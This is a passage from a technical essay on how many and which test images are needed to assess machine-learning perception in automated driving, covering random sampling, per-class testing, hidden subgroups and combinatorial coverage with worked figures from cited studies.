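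In *Random testing*, Arcuri, Iqbal and Briand (2012) studied such waiting times for software in general and found practical situations in which random testing is viable. Whether it is viable for driving depends mainly on p_min.

### The Bosch experiment

Gladisch and colleagues ran a small experiment on their ten-feature model that provides a check on the calculation. They drew 100 random sets of test cases at each of four sizes (21, 30, 50 and 100) and counted how many of the 323 pairs each set lacked. Repeating the draws without the two impossible pairs made no noticeable difference.

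In this model, a pair's probability is 1 divided by the product of the number of values each feature can take. Fog with rain has a probability of 1/4, and night with an icy street, one of the rarest pairs, has 1/20. Adding up (1 − p)^n over all 323 pairs gives the third column below.

| Images in the set | Missing pairs in the experiment | Expected, all values equally likely | Expected, fog and ice at 1% each |
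|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | about 28.5 | 29.7 | 61.5 |
| 50 | about 3.2 | 3.2 | 39.3 |
| 100 | usually 0, sometimes 1 or 2 | 0.15 | 31.5 |
| 1,000 | not run | practically 0 | 2.5 |

With an expected 0.15 missing pairs, about six in seven sets of 100 images should cover every pair, which closely matches the experiment. The general formula overestimates the number of images needed for a 95 percent chance of covering every pair, giving 176 where the exact sum gives 121. For the same chance of covering all 2,257 triples, the formula gives about 640 images, and for all 11,520 states, about 142,000.

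Gladisch and colleagues take the experiment as evidence against random collection, since their software covers all pairs with 21 cases. I think this argument is weak at this scale, because a hundred extra images take little effort to collect, and a tester may well prefer that to staging 21 prescribed scenes. The stronger argument comes from the experiment's assumption that every value of a feature is equally likely, which put fog in half of its images and ice on the road in a fifth.

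The last column changes only how often the conditions occur. Fog and ice each occur in 1 percent of images, independently, and the other four street conditions share the remaining 99 percent equally. After 100 images, the expected number of missing pairs is 31.5, about two hundred times as many as before, and nearly all of them involve fog or ice. After 1,000 images, two or three pairs are still expected to be missing. Fog and ice occur together in one of every 10,000 images on average, so it takes about 30,000 images to have a 95 percent chance of including that pair. The general formula gives a far higher number than needed, about 88,000 images, because it treats all 323 pairs as if they were as rare as the rarest.

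### Rarity in recorded driving

The one percent figure for fog and ice is an assumption, but researchers have measured how rare difficult situations are in real driving. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6,391,012 miles of driving logs from Waymo, the robotaxi company, for unusual or difficult situations such as construction zones, risky encounters with cyclists, and animals or furniture on the road. Automatic rules picked out 6,888 miles, or 0.1 percent. Human reviewers kept about 30 percent of that, so all the categories combined made up about 0.03 percent of the driving, and any particular situation is rarer still. The rules relied on labels produced by software, so they could easily have missed scenes in which the software overlooked the unusual object.

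In *SearchAD*, Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues (2026) counted individual rare objects and scenes in driving images. They had people search 423,798 images from eleven existing datasets for 90 rare classes, including wheelchairs, people on crutches, animals, fog and snow. They didn't select promising images first, because that would have made the rare classes look more common than they are. In the 344,966 training and validation images, each of the 30 rarest classes appears fewer than 250 times, and some appear fewer than 50 times.

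A class with 50 images appears in about 1 in 6,900 images. Collecting 299 examples of it from the same sources would take about 2 million images. If the examples also had to meet a condition that holds in a tenth of cases, such as darkness or heavy rain, it would take about 20 million. These frequencies apply to the datasets rather than the road, since the researchers chose the eleven sources partly for their diversity.

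The labelling took eight months, and the annotators spent an average of more than a minute on each image. At one minute per image, labelling the 30 million images for the five-condition case would take 500,000 hours, or about 290 person-years at 1,700 working hours a year.

One way to reduce labelling is to record everything, search the recordings for rare cases with software, and label only those. Embacher and colleagues tested eight models on this kind of search without further training. The best scored 14.27 percent on a measure that reaches 100 percent when every relevant image ranks above every irrelevant one. Its errors included confusing medical vehicles with medical staff and a dirty windscreen with fog. Software can therefore help find more examples, but a tester can't assume that a case is absent just because the search didn't return it.

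### The Wuppertal estimate

Gottschalk and colleagues, at the University of Wuppertal, estimated how many labelled camera frames it would take to prove directly that a car's perception is good enough for it to drive more safely than a human. They started from the 2019 rate of traffic deaths in Germany, which was 4.0 per billion kilometres, or one per 250 million kilometres. Their worst case multiplies this distance by an arbitrary factor of ten, because not every death is the fault of a human driver.

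| Step | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Distance per fatal accident | 250 million km | 2.5 billion km |
| Distance between labelled frames | 10 m | 1 m |
| Frames per fatal accident | 25 billion | 2.5 trillion |
| Factor for statistical confidence | 3.0 | 9.2 |
| Factor for greater safety than a human | 10 | 100 |
| Share of the permitted risk left to perception | 1/2 | 1/10 |
| Frames to label | 1.5 trillion | 23,000 trillion |
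| Labelling cost per frame | €0.775 | €22.50 |
| Total labelling cost | €1.16 trillion | about €518,000 trillion |

The first three rows give the number of frames in which a human driver would cause one death. The next two factors multiply that number. Other parts of the car can also kill people, so perception may use only a share of the allowance, and dividing by that share raises the number again. The paper's text puts the highest cost at 51,800 trillion euros, but its table and the multiplication both give ten times as much. Germany's economic output in 2019 was 3.5 trillion euros, so even the best case would cost a third of that.

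Most of these inputs are guesses, as the paper says, so the result spans four orders of magnitude. Replacing deaths with injuries would cut the amount of data by a factor of about a hundred. The estimate also concerns proof at the level of fatal accidents, a much harder standard than a limit on missed objects. The stop-sign test described earlier needed only 100,000 images because it allowed 2 misses in 1,000. The Wuppertal figures still establish that nobody will prove a fatality rate by labelling random frames. The paper adds that this leaves open whether the car would be safe.

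Redundancy could reduce the number of frames needed. If a car has two networks that fail independently, and only the failure of both is dangerous, each network needs to meet only the square root of the original limit. In the best case this cuts 1.5 trillion frames to about 52 million. Gottschalk and colleagues tested whether failures are independent by training networks on small collections of letters, digits and objects. Even networks that differed in training data, design and starting values made errors with a correlation of nearly 0.6. Special training could remove the correlation, but it made the individual networks worse.

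### Drives, conditions and places

All the formulas so far assume that images are independent, but images from one drive are not. In the Wuppertal estimate, frames less than a metre apart are strongly correlated and frames 10 metres apart are hardly correlated at all. That distance may be reasonable for the objects in view, but it is much too short for weather, because a road that is foggy at one point is nearly always still foggy 10 metres on.

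At 30 frames per second, 30 million images amount to 278 hours of driving. If every hour is a separate drive with its own weather, the collection holds only 278 samples of weather. Fog that affects 1 percent of drives would appear in about three of them on average, with a 6 percent chance of appearing in none. The 299 examples of the rare combination might also be much weaker evidence than their number suggests, since 299 frames are only 10 seconds of video and could all show the same child.

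If the drives are a fair sample of real use, correlation between images doesn't bias the estimated failure rate. But it makes the confidence interval wider than the formula gives, and a rare combination takes more images to reach. Testers should therefore count different people for clothing and different drives for weather.

Conditions also depend on one another, so multiplying their frequencies can badly underestimate or overestimate how often they occur together. If fog and ice each occur in 1 percent of images but a fifth of the icy images are also foggy, the pair occurs once in 500 images instead of once in 10,000, and about 1,500 images are enough instead of the 30,000 needed if the conditions were independent. It is just as easy to overestimate how common a combination is. Children may make up a tenth of all pedestrians but only a hundredth of those out at night in fog. The five-condition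 case is then ten times rarer than the product of the frequencies, and finding a single example takes 3 million images. If we know only that five conditions each occur in 10 percent of images, the combination could occur in anywhere from 0 to 10 percent of them.

Where the data come from can matter more than how much there is. Hauer and colleagues warn that more recordings from the flatlands are unlikely to contain mountain scenarios. In the SearchAD counts, the part of nuScenes that Embacher and colleagues used contains 56 of the 90 rare classes in 80,314 images, while WildDash2 contains 80 in 5,068 images. A combination that doesn't occur where the car collects its data has zero probability of appearing in the sample, however large n is.

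Abrecht and colleagues consider it very difficult to obtain an approximately independent sample from the full range of driving conditions. That range also changes over time. They give electric scooters, which many existing datasets lack, as an example of a road user that nobody had planned for.

### Are the missing combinations too rare to matter?

In defense of random testing, any single combination too rare to turn up in the sample is also too rare to add much to the failure rate. A combination with frequency p is missing from a sample of n images with probability (1 − p)^n, and it can add at most p to the failure rate. The product of the two is never more than about 0.37/n. With 100,000 images, the expected contribution of one unseen combination is therefore below 4 in a million, even if the component fails on it every time.

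There may be many rare combinations. Suppose that 10,000 non-overlapping combinations each make up one in a million encounters. Together they account for 1 percent of encounters. A random set of 100,000 images will contain about 950 of these combinations and lack the other 9,050. About one encounter in 110 on the road then involves a combination that has no test image.

Even so, random testing measures this group's contribution to overall risk better than the number of gaps suggests. The set includes about 1,000 images from the group. If the component fails on a tenth of them, those failures count toward the overall rate in the right proportion, and the estimate of total risk remains sound. But the test can't show how the failures are distributed among the combinations, because almost every combination in the set has only one image. A component that fails a tenth of the time on every one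 of the 10,000 combinations would produce much the same results as one that always fails on 1,000 of them and never on the rest. Developers could repair the second component's weaknesses if they knew about them.

The reply also assumes that all failures are equally bad. Abrecht and colleagues define risk as exposure times severity and note that rare, severe events can matter as much as frequent, mild ones. If a miss in one combination does a thousand times as much harm as an average miss, then that combination, at 1 in 100,000 encounters, counts as much as an ordinary condition that makes up 1 percent of encounters. An unweighted failure rate does not reflect this difference in harm.

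An event that is rare per image may be common across a fleet. If a test of 300,000 random images finds no failures, we can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000. At a rate just under that limit, a fleet that encounters a billion pedestrians a year would miss about 10,000 of them.

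## Why one example per object class says little about the class

Random sampling takes a long time to reach rare cases, so testers often choose some images to cover a list of cases instead. Per-class coverage uses the shortest list available, the component's set of output labels, such as pedestrian, cyclist and car. The idea that one example can represent a whole class comes from a method that works well in ordinary software.

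### Equivalence classes

Nobody can test a car's brake controller at every possible speed. In an example from *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (Wiesbrock and Großmann, 2024), testers divide speed into four ranges: 0 to 5 km/h, 5 to 30, 30 to 80, and 80 to 200. They assume that every speed within a range gives the same test result, so a test at 35 km/h also covers 72. This assumption is called the uniformity hypothesis, and a set of inputs that the program treats alike is an equivalence class. Eclipse S-CORE's *Verification methods and derivation techniques*, guidance from an open-source project for vehicle software, concludes that testers need only one test case from each class.

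Testing one example per class is reasonable if the classes follow the structure of the program. If a programmer wrote one rule for all speeds between 30 and 80 km/h, the program runs the same instructions at 35 and at 72. Mistakes are more likely at the edges, for example where someone typed "less than" instead of "at most", so testers usually add cases at 30 and 80.

The software part of ISO 26262 lists forming and analysing equivalence classes as one way to derive test cases for a unit of software. The other three ways in the 2011 edition, as reproduced by Salay and Czarnecki, are analysing the requirements, analysing boundary values, and guessing where errors are likely. Salay and Czarnecki adapt the list to learned components by applying it to the requirements for the whole data set, including the training images. Testers divide the possible inputs by several characteristics and sample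 from different combinations of the resulting groups. Higher-risk inputs should be better represented, so that the component makes fewer errors on them.

This requires much more than one image per object class, because characteristics such as lighting and posture would divide the pedestrians into many groups. However, Salay and Czarnecki also describe each group as a set of inputs "intended to produce similar behaviour". A programmer can write code that treats all the inputs in a group alike, but nobody can make a trained network do the same.

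### What an object label groups together

The speed ranges group inputs that follow the same path through the program, whereas an object label groups images that have the same correct answer. Even in ordinary software, inputs with the same correct answer can follow different paths. Suppose a program checks whether a number is prime by looking it up in a list of small primes. It should answer "yes" for both 7 and 7,919, but it will get only 7 right. A tester who treated "prime" as an equivalence class and tried only 7 would miss the fault.

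The label "pedestrian" covers both a man in a yellow jacket at noon and a child in a dark coat at night. The network may rely on quite different patterns in the two images, so a correct result on one may be weak evidence about the other. Researchers nevertheless use the vocabulary of equivalence classes for object labels. *Coverage Testing of Deep Learning Models using Dataset Characterization* (Mani, Sankaran and colleagues, 2019) defines "equivalence partitioning" as a measure of how evenly test images are spread over the labels. The score for a class is the number of its test images multiplied by the number of classes and divided by the total number of images, so a perfectly even set scores 1 for every class. The score does not measure how varied the images within a class are.

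Mani and colleagues add three other measures to this one, using the vectors inside the network to assess how many test images lie near the centre of their class and how many lie near the boundary with another class. Handwritten ones and sevens, for instance, share more strokes than ones and eights, so a test set needs examples that are easy to confuse. On test sets that met all four measures, the accuracy of two widely used networks fell by more than 70 percent. Much of that drop follows from the design of the measures, which favour images near the boundary, where the network is least certain. The result still shows that a score can depend heavily on which members of a class the testers choose.

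In Wiesbrock and Großmann's version of the uniformity hypothesis for learned components, all images in a group have the same *probability* of failure, and testers should keep dividing the groups until they expect this to be true. This version no longer justifies testing only one image per group. If every image in a group has a 5 percent chance of failing, the group is uniform, but a single test image will usually pass. Wiesbrock and Großmann calculate that checking a claimed failure rate of 5 percent to within a tenth of its value takes at least 9,326 tests in a single group, of which at most 513 may fail.

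Cheng and Yan (2021), in *Testing Autonomous Systems with Believed Equivalence Refinement*, treat an equivalence class for a network as a belief that new tests can disprove. Experts might believe that a component will detect the vehicle in front whenever the weather is sunny and the road is straight. Testers keep this belief as long as all available tests in the class give the same result. If the component misses a white vehicle on a snow-covered road in sunshine, the testers have to improve the component or split the class, for example by adding snow as a feature.

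Testing one image per class cannot disprove the assumption that a component behaves the same way on every member of a class, because that would take two conflicting results from the same class. When testers do find conflicting results, they can always remove the conflict by splitting the class and giving each exceptional image its own class. This explains the exception but gives no basis for predicting the result on the next image. Cheng and Yan try to avoid such single-image classes by checking how the network responds to slightly altered inputs.

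### The arithmetic of one example

Suppose a component gets 5 percent of pedestrian images wrong. It then has a 95 percent chance of passing a test on one randomly chosen pedestrian image. If it has the same failure rate on each of ten object classes and is tested on one random image from each, it passes all ten tests with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. The table gives the same calculation for other failure rates and for 38 classes, the number of labels in one of the street datasets discussed below.

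| Failure rate in every class | One example passes | Ten classes all pass | 38 classes all pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99.5% | 95% | 83% |
| 5% | 95% | 60% | 14% |
| 20% | 80% | 11% | 0.02% |

A component that fails 0.5 percent of the time fails a tenth as often as one that fails 5 percent of the time, but it is only about 1.6 times as likely to pass all ten tests. A clean result therefore hardly helps a buyer tell the two apart. For a single class, one pass rules out only failure rates above 95 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

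A failed test is also hard to interpret. With 38 classes and a 5 percent failure rate in each, about two of the 38 tests will fail on average. A developer who sees failures for trucks and traffic signs may start work on those two classes, although the component is no worse at them than at the other 36.

One example gives no estimate of spread either. The usual formula for the variance of m measurements is

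s² = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (m − 1),

where x̄ is their average. With m = 1, both the top and the bottom are zero and the formula has no value. This matters for measurements such as the component's confidence score. A score of 0.9 on one pedestrian could come from a component that scores between 0.88 and 0.92 on all of them, or from one that scores 0.9 on half and 0.1 on the rest.

These figures assume that the example is random. People who need one picture of a pedestrian are more likely to pick a clear one. Suppose 95 percent of pedestrians are easy cases, which the component misses 1 percent of the time, and 5 percent are difficult cases, which it misses 81 percent of the time. The overall miss rate is again 5 percent. But the component detects an easy example 99 percent of the time, so with one easy example from each of ten such classes, it passes all ten tests about 90 percent of the time, compared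 with 60 percent for random examples.

If a component fails on 5 percent of the images in a class, a test needs 59 random images from that class to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one failure. Testing ten such classes to the same standard takes 590 images. This number is too modest to justify testing only one image per class.

### When testing by class beats random testing

Dividing the inputs into classes can still find failures more effectively than drawing the same number of images at random. *Practical Considerations In Using Partition Testing* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 1995) reports a proof by Weyuker and Jeng that it does so when all classes are the same size and receive the same number of tests. Chen and Yu extended the result to classes of different sizes, provided that the number of tests in each class is proportional to its size.

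The reason is short enough to give here. Let class i make up a share wᵢ of all inputs and have failure rate λᵢ. If n tests are divided in proportion to the shares, they all pass with probability

(1 − λ₁)^(w₁n) · (1 − λ₂)^(w₂n) · …,

whereas n random tests all pass with probability

(w₁(1 − λ₁) + w₂(1 − λ₂) + …)^n.

The first expression is the n-th power of a weighted geometric mean, and the second is the n-th power of the arithmetic mean of the same numbers with the same weights. The geometric mean is never larger, so proportional testing is never more likely than random sampling to miss every failure. If all classes have the same failure rate, the two methods are equally likely to miss every failure.

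Per-class coverage ignores the sizes of the classes, so this guarantee doesn't extend to it. Suppose pedestrians make up half of all objects and the component fails on 10 percent of them, while nine other classes have no failures. Ten random images include at least one failure 40 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for one image per class. If the weak class makes up 1 percent of objects and the component fails on half of them, ten random images include a failure only 5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for one image per class. Per-class coverage is therefore useful for discovering that a component fails often on a rare class.

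*A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998) goes further in defending testing by class and argues that some earlier conclusions about its inefficiency were wrong. That debate is about which method is better for a given number of tests. Even if testing by class won every such comparison, one passed test per class would still provide very little evidence about the untested images.

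### Subgroups inside a class

The Lamarr Institute's *An Approach to Granular Testing of Deep Neural Networks* describes a simulation experiment that shows how much results can vary within the pedestrian class. Researchers at Germany's Fraunhofer IAIS trained a network on scenes from CARLA, a driving simulator. They generated test images in which only the pedestrian's position changed, and measured how much the region the network marked as a pedestrian overlapped with the true one.

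The network did better on nearby pedestrians than on distant ones, as expected, but its results also differed between the left and right sides of the scene in a way that distance couldn't explain. A tester with one pedestrian image could have obtained a good or a poor result depending on where the person stood. According to the article, position alone may not explain a low score, because position, contrast and partial concealment can interact.

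Oakden-Rayner and colleagues named the problem of unrecorded subgroups in medicine in their 2019 paper *Hidden stratification causes clinically meaningful failures in machine learning for medical imaging*. A stratum is a subgroup of a class, and it is hidden if the labels don't record it. Suppose a program has to find tumours in scans, and 5 percent of the tumours belong to a rare, aggressive type. If the program finds 96 percent of the common tumours and 40 percent of the rare ones, it finds 93.2 percent overall. Since both types are labelled "tumour", the test result doesn't show the difference, although patients with the aggressive type may be harmed most by a missed tumour.

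Gladisch and colleagues cite the paper as a reason to analyse subgroups separately in safety-critical fields. One of the paper's remedies, schema completion, extends the list of labels to include the important subgroups. A domain model can help people decide what to add, but the remedy only works for subgroups that somebody thinks of.

Newer methods search for weak subgroups automatically. Wiesbrock and Großmann discuss one called PromptAttack, which uses AI to identify groups of related inputs that a model is especially likely to misclassify. They object that the method takes the existing data and their frequencies as given, so it cannot reveal weaknesses that those assumptions hide. For example, if the data contain no wheelchair users, searching the data will not show that the component misses them. Wiesbrock and Großmann still consider such methods useful alongside their own, which starts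 from a description of the operational design domain.

### Correct frequencies for single features

Once testers have recorded features such as fog and time of day, they can match the frequency of each one to real use. A feature's marginal distribution gives the frequency of each of its values, regardless of the other features. The joint distribution gives the frequency of every full combination of values. The marginal distributions can all be correct while the joint distribution is wrong, as the earlier example of rain and night showed.

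Suppose fog and night each occur in 10 percent of real driving, and a test set of 1,000 images matches both figures. Two conditions with frequencies a and b occur together with a frequency between max(0, a + b − 1) and min(a, b), so here fog and night occur together in between 0 and 10 percent of images. The next table shows three test sets with the same marginal distributions. Each image contains one pedestrian, and the component misses 40 percent of pedestrians in fog at night and 1 percent in all other conditions.

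| Relation between fog and night | Fog at night | Fog by day | Clear nights | Clear days | Expected miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never together | 0 | 100 | 100 | 800 | 1.0% |
| Independent | 10 | 90 | 90 | 810 | 1.4% |
| Always together | 100 | 0 | 0 | 900 | 4.9% |

An auditor who compared only the marginal distributions would accept all three sets, although the measured miss rate differs almost fivefold between them.

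Matching the frequencies of pairs as well still doesn't determine the frequencies of larger combinations. Suppose night, fog and dark clothes each occur in half of all images, and each pair occurs in a quarter, as it would if the conditions were independent. All three never occur together if a quarter of the images have none of the conditions and the rest are divided equally among the three possible pairs. If instead a quarter of the images have only night, a quarter only fog, a quarter only dark clothes and a quarter all three, then all three occur together in a quarter of the images. The frequencies of single conditions and pairs are the same in both cases.

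The Bosch model has ten features with 27 values in total. The shares for each feature must add up to 100 percent, so the marginal distributions consist of 17 independent numbers. The joint distribution over all 11,520 states consists of 11,519, so knowing the marginal distributions leaves 11,502 independent numbers undetermined.

In practice, testers may still get a fairly close estimate of accuracy from the marginal distributions alone, as Wiesbrock and Großmann found with PETA, a public collection of pedestrian images labelled with attributes. They trained a network on these images and selected several test sets from them. One selection gave every combination of attributes equal weight, others matched only the marginal distributions, and another also used estimates of how the attributes depend on one another. They used the developer's accuracy figure, about 95.5 percent, as the reference.

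Equal weighting produced an accuracy clearly different from the reference. Matching the marginal distributions brought the result much closer, and modelling the dependencies brought it closer still. Taking the marginal distributions from the researchers' own estimates instead of the dataset made little difference. But the test images came from the training data, so the experiment measured only how well each selection reproduced the developer's figure. It also used overall accuracy, which can be almost right even if the results for a rare combination are badly wrong.

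### Two street datasets

Gladisch and colleagues examined the combinations in two public collections of street images. In the first, Cityscapes, annotators marked every region of each image with a label such as road, person or car. The researchers counted each of 34 labels as present in an image if it covered at least 50 pixels. Each pair of labels has four possible combinations: both present, both absent, only the first present, or only the second present. The 561 pairs therefore have 2,244 combinations.

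The second collection was A2D2, Audi's AEV Autonomous Driving Dataset, which was used earlier as the example of a collection that contains every label. Its 38 labels form 703 pairs.

| Data | Images listed | Combinations of two labels | Share present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, training | 2,307 | 2,244 | 89.8% |
| Cityscapes, validation | 464 | 2,244 | 82.9% |
| A2D2 | 10,557 | 2,812 | 96.4% |

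In A2D2, 602 pairs of labels occur in all four combinations of present and absent, and 101 pairs lack one combination. The labels with the most missing combinations are dirt left by rain, speed bumps and the camera car. A test set can therefore contain every label and still lack some combinations of just two labels.

The gap seems smaller on a closer look at Cityscapes, because three labels never vary in its training images. The camera car and the area outside the region of interest appear in every image, and number plates appear in none. Each of these labels therefore lacks at least two combinations with every other label. Each forms 31 pairs with labels that do vary, and these 93 pairs lack two combinations each, which makes 186. The three pairs among the constant labels lack three each, which adds 9. Together these account for 195 of about 229 missing combinations.

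Without the three constant labels, about 98 percent of the remaining combinations are present in the training data. The validation images also contain no tunnels, and leaving out tunnels as well raises the validation figure from 82.9 to about 93 percent. We can therefore learn little about driving from most of the missing combinations. A collection of images full of cars must show some number plates, so their absence from the labels probably reflects how people labelled the images rather than what was on the street.

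The labels are also a substitute for the features that matter. Gladisch and colleagues used them because the datasets lack detailed information about the conditions in each image. A complete set of label pairs would show that pedestrians appear both with and without a bus, but not whether any pedestrian wore dark clothes or any image was taken in fog. So although the audits overstate the gaps in one respect, they also leave out the most important ones.

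Full coverage of this kind would be a low standard. Software calculated that 13 suitable images would be enough to include all 2,244 combinations in Cityscapes, and that adding 4 images to the existing training set would complete its coverage. A single crowded street scene with every label would satisfy the weakest form of per-class coverage.

The difference between the training and validation sets matters more for testing. Gladisch and colleagues point out that the validation images contain fewer combinations than the training images, so validation may miss some interactions. If a component has learned to handle tunnels badly, a validation set without tunnels can't reveal it.

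### Taking many examples per class

The obvious repair is to require a hundred or a thousand images of each class. This helps less if the images resemble one another.

Survey statisticians have a formula for this. Suppose the images come in groups of k, such as frames from the same drive, and that the results for two images in the same group have correlation ρ. For estimating a failure rate, N images are then worth only about

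N / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Take 1,000 pedestrian images and a correlation of 0.1. If they come from 10 drives with 100 images each, they are worth about 92 independent images. If they come from 200 drives with 5 images each, they are worth about 714. Adding more frames from the same 10 drives could never raise the first figure above 100. Such correlation is likely in driving because, as the Lamarr Institute article notes, a model with a weakness in one scene will probably have it in later scenes too.

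Images from many separate drives can also lack some combinations of features. Suppose half of 1,000 pedestrian images show children and half were taken at night. If all the children appear by day and all the adults at night, the set contains no child at night, and collecting another 1,000 images in the same way would add none. Testers also couldn't tell whether a higher miss rate in the night images came from darkness or from something about adults. If age and time of day varied independently, there would be about 250 images of each combination, and testers could separate the two effects.

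Many examples per class help only to the extent that they vary independently in the features that affect the component. In real conditions these features often vary together, so testers may have to deliberately add images of uncommon combinations, such as children at night, and then correct the failure rate for the change in proportions.

Testers also have to know which features matter. Before the experiment with pedestrian positions, few people would have thought to balance the left and right sides of the scene. Random collection varies even the features that nobody planned for, whereas staged or simulated images may hold them fixed. For example, a simulator can produce ten thousand images that cover every combination of fog, light and clothing but show the same few human figures. A component that passes a test on these images may still fail on people whose bodies or movements look different.

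## Testing every combination of a few features

Testers who add uncommon combinations on purpose have to know which ones their images lack and how few new images would supply them. Combinatorial testing, a method from ordinary software, lets them work out both. They choose a small number t and require every valid combination of t values to appear at least once. The t-way combinatorial coverage of a data set D is

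CC_t(D) = (valid t-way combinations that appear in D) / (valid t-way combinations in the domain model).

A covering array is a set of tests with a coverage of 1. For t = 2, it contains every pair of values that the domain model allows.

### A covering array built by hand

A scene might have four features, each with an ordinary value and a difficult one: day or night, clear or foggy, adult or child, and light or dark clothes. These allow 16 combinations. There are six ways to choose two features and four pairs of values for each choice, which makes 24 pairs, and five well-chosen tests can cover all 24.

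| Test | Time of day | Weather | Person | Clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | day | clear | adult | light |
| 2 | day | fog | child | dark |
| 3 | night | clear | child | dark |
| 4 | night | fog | adult | dark |
| 5 | night | fog | child | light |

Test 1 has only ordinary values, and each of the other tests has exactly one ordinary value, in a different column each time. For time of day and weather, test 1 covers day with clear weather, test 2 covers day with fog, test 3 covers night with clear weather, and tests 4 and 5 cover night with fog. For the same reason, the tests cover all four combinations of values in any other two columns.

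None of the array's five tests has a dark-clothed child in fog at night, although any three of those conditions occur together in one of them. A component that fails only when all four are present would pass every test, even though the tests cover every pair.

The scheme extends to more features. With six tests, every feature again takes its ordinary value in test 1, and each takes its difficult value in three of the other five tests, with a different three for every feature. There are ten ways to choose three tests out of five, so six tests can cover ten features. Any two of these choices share at least one test, in which both features take their difficult values. Because the choices differ, each feature also takes its difficult value in some test where the other is ordinary. Ten tests built in the same way, with each feature taking its difficult value in five of the last nine, cover all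 pairs of values for 126 features, which have about 8.5 × 10³⁷ states.

A small number of tests is enough because each image covers many pairs. An image described by k features contains k(k − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 for four features, 45 for ten and 7,875 for 126. Adding a feature creates more pairs to cover, but each image also contains more pairs. The number of tests needed to cover every pair grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, while the number of states grows exponentially.

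### Sizes for the Bosch models

Gladisch and colleagues used PICT, an open-source tool from Microsoft, to generate covering arrays for their ten-feature street scene. The last column below is a lower bound that follows from the number of values each feature has.

| t | Combinations to cover | Tests from PICT | Fewest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 321 | 21 | at least 20 |
| 3 | 2,217 | 73 | at least 60 |
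| 4 | 9,866 | 210 | at least 180 |
| 5 | 29,600 | 544 | at least 360 |
| 6 | 60,704 | 1,224 | at least 720 |
| 8 | 75,424 | 4,393 | at least 2,880 |

The model has five street conditions and four times of day, which form 20 pairs. Each image can show only one of those pairs, so covering all pairs takes at least 20 images. For triples, the three sky values raise the minimum to 60. The features with the most values therefore largely determine the size of the array, and a tester who divides the day into eight periods instead of four will need at least twice as many tests.

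The share of the 9,216 permitted states that must be tested rises with t, from 0.2 percent for pairs (21 tests) to 13 percent for the six-way array and 48 percent for the eight-way array. Testers therefore have a reason to stop at a small t, but they then miss many larger combinations. Each test contains 210 four-way combinations, so the 21 tests for pairs contain at most 4,410 of the 9,866, which is less than half, however they are arranged. A dark-clothed child in fog at night is certain to appear only if the tester runs all 210 tests in the four-way array.

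The reduction is much greater for larger models. The Bosch model of roads and lanes has 1.8 trillion states but only 6,604 pairs, which PICT covered with 420 tests in under a second. Roads alone took 185 tests and lanes alone took 210.

These tests are still only descriptions of scenes, so Gladisch and colleagues suggest either generating matching images or giving the descriptions to the people who collect data.

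### Exclusions and existing images

A domain model without exclusions would make PICT generate test cases for scenes that can't exist, and the coverage of a real data set could never reach 100 percent. Excluded pairs aren't always obvious from the rules. For example, if one rule allows ice on the road only below freezing and another forbids heavy rain below freezing, then ice and heavy rain can't occur together, even though neither rule mentions that pair.

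Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, therefore check each combination separately. They fix its values and use a logic solver to search for a complete state that obeys all the rules. With t fixed, the number of checks grows only moderately with the number of features. Counting all valid states exactly is much harder, and no efficient general method is known.

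Testers rarely start with an empty data set. PICT accepts existing tests as seeds and generates new tests for the combinations they miss. The Bosch team already had eight scenarios, which contained 175 of the 321 pairs, or 55 percent. PICT added 15 tests to cover the remaining 146. The total of 23 is only two more than in an array built from scratch, and the team could keep its existing scenarios.

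Seeding also shows how many extra tests a feature can require when it is discovered late. Gladisch and colleagues added road friction, with four values, to the model of roads and lanes. A fresh array still needed 420 tests, because the tests already varied enough to accommodate the new values. But if all 420 existing tests had used normal friction, covering the missing combinations took 63 more. When the team instead gave each existing test a random friction value, nine of ten attempts needed no further tests and the tenth needed one. Features that vary by chance during collection can therefore require fewer extra tests when they are added to the model later.

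### Asking for more images of important combinations

Plain coverage counts a combination as done after one image. Cheng and colleagues replace this with a required number. An expert gives each value a weight, and the requirement for a combination is normally the product of its weights. For combinations of k values,

coverage = Σ min(n_c, w_c) / Σ w_c,

where the sums run over all valid combinations c, n_c is the number of images that contain c, and w_c is the number required. They call this quantitative k-projection coverage, because the calculation keeps k features at a time and ignores the others. If every weight is 1, it is the same as t-way coverage with t = k.

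Suppose night has weight 2, fog has weight 3, and day and clear weather have weight 1. The data set then needs one clear day image, two clear night images, three foggy day images and six foggy night images. A set with 100, 2, 3 and 1 of these, respectively, has full ordinary coverage of the four pairs. Its weighted coverage is (1 + 2 + 3 + 1)/12, or 58 percent, and the 99 extra clear day images do not raise it.

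The number of images required stays manageable as long as k is small. Twenty features with three values each have about 3.5 billion states, but only 1,710 pairs and 30,780 triples. (The paper prints 10,260 for the triples, which doesn't match its own formula.)

Cheng and colleagues tried the method on a detector for the car in front. They described scenes by the weather, the shape of the lane, the number of lanes, the lane the car was in, and whether there was a vehicle ahead or an oncoming one. They excluded the pairing of a one-lane road with driving in the second lane, which is impossible. Starting from five existing images, their software repeatedly chose the description that would add the most new pairs. They generated six more images with a driving simulator, and the full set then covered all 69 valid pairs. The experiment shows that the software can fill gaps in coverage, but they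 did not measure whether the added images exposed more failures of the detector.

The quality of the weights also depends on the judgment of the expert who sets them. The expert can use them to reflect that missing a child matters more than missing a parked car, but the paper gives no method for deriving them from harm or exposure.

### Comparing two data sets

A developer may care less about the whole domain model than about whether the component will meet combinations that its training data lacked. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, use a measure for this that Lanus, Freeman, Kuhn and Kacker had proposed in 2021. The set-difference coverage of new data T relative to training data S is

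SDCC_t(T, S) = (t-way combinations in T but not in S) / (t-way combinations in T).

A value of 0 means that every combination in T also occurs in S, and a value of 1 means that none does. Swapping S and T can change the value. In the earlier comparison of aircraft images, it was about six times as high in one direction as in the other.

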